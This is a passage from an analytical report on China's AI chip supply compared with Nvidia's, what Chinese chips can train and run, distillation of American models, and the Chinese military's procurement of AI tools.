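| Nvidia, Epoch AI | 4,500,000 | 5,900,000 | – |

In McGuire's median case, Huawei produces less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and the figure falls to 1 percent by 2027. In the high case, it is 5 percent in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

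McGuire called 800,000 chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI later used the same number as its central estimate, which suggests that McGuire's median was too low. This makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. At the conversion rates above, McGuire's two cases for 2026 come to about 630,000 and 1.27 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's figure falls between them. Epoch AI's percentage is close to McGuire's high case partly because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make fewer chips.

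American officials have given much lower figures. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeated that estimate in 2026. As a forecast of shipments, it was too low. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2025 alone. The official estimate may have been closer to what Huawei could have made without its stocks of foreign parts, but the officials did not explain how they reached it.

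The highest estimates of China's chip output usually count dies rather than finished chips. SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Each Ascend 950 needs two dies, plus memory, which is scarcer. McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Analysts who think Huawei had plenty of stockpiled memory estimate far more finished chips from the same dies.

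According to IDC's newer data, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's estimate. That is possible because the 950DT was due only late in the year, but it is also the chip that most needs scarce HBM. If Huawei only repeated its first half, it would ship about 1.1 million chips in the year, and their computing power would be nearer 3 percent of Nvidia's.

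### Other chipmakers, and performance in use

Nvidia is the largest supplier of AI chips in the United States and Huawei is the largest in China, but both countries have others. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. McGuire estimates that its 2025 output, about 3 million chips, had 34 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. In China, Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in a year, which would add 12 percent to McGuire's high estimate of Huawei's total.

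The other Chinese makers are growing, but their chips are weak. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent of shipments in China, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent, according to IDC. Together they shipped about 380,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives figures for these companies' past sales that work out to between 0.13 and 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip. At that rate, the 380,000 chips had the computing power of only about 70,000 H100s, though newer models may be better.

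Adding a third to Nvidia's total to account for Google's chips, and around 15 percent to Huawei's to account for its Chinese rivals' chips, lowers China's share from 3.8 percent to about 3.3 percent. Counting chips from Amazon and AMD, which neither Epoch AI nor McGuire does, would lower it further. But not all of Nvidia's output goes to the United States. Nvidia sells to many other countries, and some of its chips are in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers.

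The Ascend chips also perform worse than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire, although its specifications suggest 76 percent. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, 880,000 H100-equivalents would become about 700,000. Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain that CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, is unstable and badly documented. CANN is twelve years newer than CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent.

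A discount of one-fifth is only a rough guide, because the same chip can perform very differently with different software. Epoch AI cites tests in which a recent Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software has room to improve in the same way. DeepSeek has already sped up inference on the 950DT considerably, according to the Russian-language article *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026). Better software could recover some of the lost performance without new chips.

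### The chips China already has

A year's output is also different from the stock of chips in use. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up every AI chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, up to about the end of 2025:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
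| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion article estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

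ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of about 20 million, which gives China 14 percent. That is several times Huawei's share of new output, because about two-thirds of the Chinese total is American chips. China's share is likely to fall. If China added only its own chips in 2026 while Nvidia alone added 23 million H100-equivalents, China would end the year with about 8 or 9 percent.

The legal purchases look small because most of them were deliberately weakened chips. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, which count as only 224,000 H100s. That count understates their usefulness, since the H20 has fast memory and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models.

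Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median is lower. Epoch's estimate combines two methods. One uses indictments and news reports of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and assumes that about a quarter of such diversion comes to light. The other multiplies the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each one handles.

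Reported smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Neither case proves that all the missing chips reached China, but investigators surely miss some smuggling too, so a total of several hundred thousand seems reasonable. Smuggled chips are less useful in very large clusters because Nvidia will not repair them.

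Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly for 2025, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled that year were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100.

### Foreign chips in 2026

It is hard to tell how much computing power reached China from Nvidia this year. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped there in the first half, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, but did not specify the models. They cannot have been mainly H200s, because the BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that "very few" of those had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). If the 678,000 chips were as weak as the H20, they would equal about 100,000 H100s in computing power. If they were all smuggled Blackwell B200s, they would equal 1.5 million. The true figure is presumably much nearer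 100,000, since the chips Nvidia can legally sell in bulk are weaker ones.

The computing power of the roughly 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong is easier to estimate, since each counts as one H100. Together they have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing could add them to China's supply by approving the imports. It has reasons not to, but the shortage is expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, around three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

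McGuire warned that sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia has delivered a small fraction of that number. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules. That is twice as many chips as Huawei will make this year. This order may matter more than the H200 sales, though each card is much weaker than an H200 and it is unclear how many Nvidia has delivered.

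Renting is probably China's largest foreign source of computing power, and also the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it at 1 million H100-equivalents by counting known projects, mostly in South-East Asia, and adding an allowance for undiscovered ones. Investors also treat the business as large. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by Jefferies, an investment bank, that the new American rule on remote access might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia expects no overall loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". If Washington enforces the rule, much of this rented supply could disappear in 2027.

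### One site: Huawei's Horinger data centre

Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest Chinese AI data centres that outsiders can measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of the site's cooling equipment and company statements that its Ascend 910B and 910C chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The chips and their supporting equipment use about 170 megawatts, and the site has cost about $6.4 billion.

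Huawei has built the site quickly. It had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026, and its capacity nearly doubled again by August. Another building was due to open around the end of 2026 and bring the total to 104,000. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028, after a building filled with Ascend 950 chips opens.

Nvidia takes 31 hours to make about as much computing power as Horinger holds. In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the Colossus data centre in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the computing power of 275,000 H200s, and American companies were already building larger ones. Chinese companies have rented as much computing power in a single deal as Horinger holds. The House committee describes a cloud company installing about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance, which would equal about 82,000 H100s.

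Despite the comparison with Nvidia, China does have large computing sites of its own. Horinger is large enough for a lot of useful work, including running models for a great many users.

### What would remain with native supply alone

Few of the Ascend chips in service today are likely to count as native. TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei's intermediary Sophgo, according to both McGuire and the House committee. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910B chips, which have one die each, and 650,000 910C chips, which have two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. Even if packaging ruined a quarter of the dies, Huawei would have needed only about 2.5 million, so TSMC could have made the dies for every Ascend chip in ChinaTalk's count.

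That does not show that they did, because SMIC was also making dies and Huawei may have kept some of TSMC's in reserve. McGuire, however, thinks most or all of the 910Bs and 910Cs may have come from Taiwan. Epoch AI reports that engineers who took apart a 910C found TSMC logic and South Korean memory. So the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk lists as homegrown are mostly Chinese designs, but an unknown and perhaps small share of them was made in China.

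China's native chips would provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output, if the 950PR's memory is Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks it could be. The 950PRs would account for 379,000 of these, and the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM for about 121,000. The total excludes 430,000 910Cs, because their memory is foreign, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Even this may be too high. CXMT was only preparing limited production of HBM3E in late October, so some of the 950DTs may not appear until 2027. Without any 950DTs, the total would be about 380,000. Adding the smaller Chinese designers' chips might bring it to between 500,000 and 650,000, but foreign factories may make some of those chips. The House committee says American rules still let many Chinese companies order less complex chips abroad.

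The committee itself takes a harsher view, writing that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips at production volume. That is hard to reconcile with the millions of Huawei phones that use SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processors. The committee's claim that China has almost no HBM of its own is better supported.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

If Huawei had to rely entirely on high-bandwidth memory from CXMT and the smaller Chinese company XMC, with no stockpile, smuggling or slower substitutes, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

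On this basis, the gap shrinks from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. These figures multiply Nvidia's lead in usable HBM by its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory. The HBM lead shrinks from 73 times to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but the lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times.

Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM grows partly because of Huawei's designs. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia*, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. But it has only twice the computing power, so each scarce gigabyte supports a third less calculation. In return, Huawei gets faster inference, because the 960DT moves 9.6 terabytes a second between memory and logic. That is more than Nvidia's B200, even though the B200 has more than twice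 the computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028, measured by memory speed, using only Chinese HBM.

China's total would be somewhat higher than Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028 and that other Chinese designers share the rest. If those designers used their share as efficiently as Huawei, the national total would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Continued production of chips like the 950PR would add a few hundred thousand more, although Huawei's published plans for later chips show no sign of this.

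Smuggled memory would raise the total much more, if Huawei could get enough of it. In Epoch AI's most extreme case, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it in 2028. Its output would then reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers this case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

The forecast for 2028 also depends on Nvidia's plans. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip that year, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If each chip used more memory, Nvidia could make fewer of them and the gap would be smaller.

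China's production could rise much faster after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least twelve times its 2028 output using Chinese memory. That would be roughly half to three-quarters of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

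Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980, a chip planned for 2029, to get this figure. The specifications since published in the Russian article are close to the guess. Memory capacity is the same, at 384 gigabytes, and 8-bit speed is about a tenth lower, at 7.2 quadrillion operations a second. At 4 bits the chip is considerably faster than Epoch AI assumed, which would help it run models that can work at such low precision.

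The number of wafers is the weaker assumption. Epoch AI cites other estimates that put China's total at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, and the same calculation with that figure gives Huawei 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

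## What AI models can be trained and run on Chinese chips?

Chinese chips can already run large Chinese AI models for very many users, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan has trained a very large model on them. Training a model as good as the best American ones is harder. One big Chinese site has enough computing power to do it in theory, but China's leading developers still do most of their important training on Nvidia chips. Their best models are about six or seven months behind America's.

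### What one large site could train

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. To estimate what a site could manage, multiply its peak speed by the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and then by the length of the run. Huawei's Horinger data centre has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, and an H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If the site ran at 30 percent of its peak speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total would be:

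81,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations

Huawei reported a utilization rate of 30 percent for a well-tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the same rate for other Chinese runs and assumes that breakdowns, restarts and delays leave 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time for useful work. If half the time were lost, the effective rate would be 15 percent and the total would fall to about 0.9 × 10^26.

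Both results are close to the amount of computation a leading American developer uses. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers both the first stage of training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error, according to an Anthropic clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

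But "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models used more, and his working guess for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26. A run of that size would take Horinger about 143 days at 30 percent, or 286 days at 15 percent.

Another developer would probably also get a weaker model from the same number of operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家.

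### Why the calculation flatters China

Epoch AI's timeline of the Horinger site shows its AI chips spread across three buildings in two separate zones. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the total at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, nearly 19 times as many as the run that reached 30 percent used. Chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others, and this gets harder to avoid as the run grows.

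Chinese chips also fall further short of their theoretical speed in training than Nvidia's do. Cunningham estimates that a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, matches about five Ascend 950DTs in raw arithmetic but eight to ten in training. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly below Nvidia's weakened H20 for training, although the 910C has about five times the H20's theoretical computing power. That rating seems too low, but it is right that the 910C loses more of its speed in training. The 15 percent rate already allows for some of these losses.

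Huawei's unstable software makes any large training run more work. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they could get nothing else.

The largest omission is everything outside the final run. Developers also test designs and data, train small trial models, and improve the finished model. Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of the whole programme's computing power. On that basis, a model that took 10^26 operations would occupy all of Horinger for this long:

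| Share of peak speed achieved | Final run | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48 days | about 8 months |
| 15% | 95 days | about 16 months |

No developer is likely to get the whole site for that long, because companies also need chips to serve their users. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China needed at least 431,000 H100-equivalents to run models and about 128,000 to train them, so Horinger alone would have nearly two-thirds of the chips needed for training. American companies also have to divide their chips between training and serving users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, as saying it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its chips for three months on one run.

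### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a very large training run. The company said in mid-2026 that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of the model for each token, about 48 billion parameters on average.

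This design makes training much cheaper. Cunningham uses a standard approximation, six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan's figure of 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

That is a tenth of the 10^26 mark in Kaplan's statement. If every parameter had been active for every token, the total would have been about 3.4 × 10^26.

Meituan said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes. Meituan's engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways and joined up to 48 machines at a time with fast links, which raised speed by about 30 percent. They never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during the run. Meituan has not published how long the training took, but Cunningham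 estimates about 33 days.

LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, which makes it competent but well short of the frontier. It is also better evidence of Chinese engineering than of China's ability to make its own chips, because TSMC probably made the logic dies for most 910Bs.

Chinese chips also seem capable of training a stronger model, Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion per token. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes the same amount as for LongCat and estimates that the initial training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days (plausible range 33 to 146), while the same number of GB300s could do it in about five.

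Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a whole programme on the scale of K3. That would be a fifth to two-fifths of the 950DTs with Chinese memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

No leading Chinese developer is known to have trained its best model entirely on Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said that it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. But Cunningham finds no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*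 (2026) reported in September that leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more Chinese chips to run them.

Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The delays followed Washington's limits on renting chips abroad. If Zhipu could have moved the work to Huawei's Ascend chips quickly and cheaply, it would have had little reason to wait.

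### Running models is easier than training them

Once a model is trained, a developer can run copies of it on separate groups of chips, each answering its own users without waiting for the others. It also helps that Huawei is less far behind in memory than in arithmetic. A GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and speed of a 950DT. Cunningham estimates that the GB300 produces about three times as many tokens, and that the two chips use about the same energy per token. The older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token.

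A modest number of these chips could run most or all of DeepSeek's paid service, depending on the mix of models. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller model, V4 Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only the larger V4 Pro. Paying customers probably use 3 to 10 trillion a day, an estimate that leaves out the free chatbot.

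DeepSeek's next step is ten times larger. The Straits Times reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. On paper, they would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, as much as Horinger has now. They would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so installing them may take a long time.

Changes in how developers train models may also help Huawei. In reinforcement learning, a model writes large numbers of answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Most of the computing goes into writing the answers, which resembles serving users. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power falls from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while the share for post-training,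 which includes reinforcement learning, rises from about 5 percent to 55 percent. If Chinese developers make the same shift, they could move more of their training to Ascends and save their Nvidia chips for pre-training.

### Distillation

Chinese developers also make up for scarce chips through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, saves its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This takes far less computing power because the stronger model's maker has already done the trial and error that led to those answers.

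DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic attributes one campaign to Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Beijing has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation, according to the Russian-language ServerNews report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

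The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap might almost double without distillation.

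These estimates are rough, because there is little direct evidence of what distillation adds to a frontier model. According to ChinaTalk, following close behind helps in other ways too, since Chinese developers can buy training data cheaply a few months after American ones paid full price, and can adopt methods already shown to work. Chinese developers have made real advances in efficiency, but American companies can usually adopt them.

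American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic believes this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects them to find ways around these defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

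Coding ability is especially hard to protect because a coding model must show the code it writes and the commands it runs. A Chinese developer can test whether the code works without seeing the model's reasoning.

Some Chinese executives worry that distillation will keep China in second place. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them. Zhang admitted that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind. ByteDance can survive falling behind because it has other businesses, but a start-up that depends on its models probably cannot.

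### Publishing the weights

Most leading Chinese developers release "open-weight" models, publishing the parameters so that anyone, including a military laboratory, can download, run and modify them. This spreads the computing work among many organisations, because users can run the models on their own chips and outsiders can improve them at their own expense. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that versions modified by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models.

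Jin and colleagues also link this openness to the chip controls. Around major American policy announcements, developers made more copies of Chinese language-model code to work on. The average rise was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. These are correlations, and Beijing was already encouraging open collaboration in technology in 2015, so the controls probably strengthened an existing trend.

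Releasing models openly only partly makes up for a lack of chips. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight GB300s to run, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so few people who download it can run it. Open release also brings in little money for new chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

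### How far behind China's best models are

China's best released models are six to seven months behind America's, according to the latest comparisons. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that Epoch AI had found a gap of that size between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's long-run average gap is about seven months. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on an index of many tests run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, while the highest-scoring Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

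The gap had looked smaller in the summer. The UK's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best American models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla compared open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones because the best open models are Chinese. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in finding a small gap.

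The true gap is probably longer than these figures suggest. Chinese models do better on tests whose questions are public, perhaps because developers have trained on similar ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. American companies also hold back their strongest models for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add two months for this, bringing the gap to about nine months.

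Tom's Hardware also says the gap between released models could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder. Even Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much to build.

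## What AI is the Chinese military buying, and what holds it back?

The PLA buys AI as small, separate tools that pick out ships in satellite images, merge data from different sensors, help staff plan operations or steer groups of drones. Outsiders know this mainly from the purchase requests that the PLA publishes to attract commercial suppliers. The PLA is clearly experimenting widely, often with the same open-weight models and chips that civilians use. It is far harder to establish how much of this works, and a shortage of chips may not be the main obstacle.

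### What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

The PLA describes its modernization in stages. "Mechanization" brought modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, "informatization" links them through networks, and "intelligentization" uses AI to make sense of the data those networks carry. The PLA is working on the last two together, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

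PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war, so the PLA aims to blind and confuse a strong opponent. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by hitting the sensors, communications and command posts that hold its forces together. "Multi-domain precision warfare" means using AI to find those weak points and help direct strikes at them.

The PLA would use AI along the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. To hit a warship, a force has to find it in images of a huge area of sea, confirm what it is, track it as it moves, choose a weapon, fire, and assess the damage. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking, and only a few concern damage assessment. Those early steps are largely pattern recognition, which AI does well.

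### What the requests ask for

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, then read many themselves and checked the Chinese originals. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data storage and virtual-reality equipment, so not all of the requests are for AI models.

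Many of the PLA's requests concern the sea. It wants software that combines data from several sensors to follow ships, recognizes submarines from sonar recordings, and helps torpedoes home in on their targets. It also wants models of underwater noise, temperature and salinity, which affect how far sound travels. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

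Other requests are for algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, or jam its signals. Probasco and colleagues interpret these requests cautiously, because the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object under observation. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake images, video and audio, drawing on material in at least ten languages, for making deepfakes.

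Much of the AI the Chinese military wants to buy is for ordinary base security. One request was for more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses.

Most of the projects have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. This looks like prototyping, with the PLA trying many ideas cheaply and expecting some to fail. This approach also brings in new suppliers. About three-quarters of the 338 suppliers in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reported no state ownership, although many of the largest were established defence organisations.

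### DeepSeek in uniform

The PLA requested language models more often in 2025, after DeepSeek released its open-weight models. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, one PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

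*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a report from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of procurement requests in six months that named DeepSeek. That is a tiny share of the notices on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells servers based mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan.

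PLA researchers like DeepSeek partly because it suits weaker hardware. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, wrote that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40 percent compared with models like GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so the comparison must be partly guesswork. The researchers also want models that run on drones and vehicles, which may lose contact with a data centre when an enemy jams their signals.

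Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and found a dozen PLA requests that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and even if the timing is right, it doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

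### Which chips, and how many

The broadest study of hardware is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, an American business-intelligence company. It covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 list a chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

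Some of the A100 records may predate the American ban of October 2022, since the count starts in 2019. The H100 records are better evidence that buyers kept trying to get banned chips, because Washington barred the H100 at about the time it reached the market.

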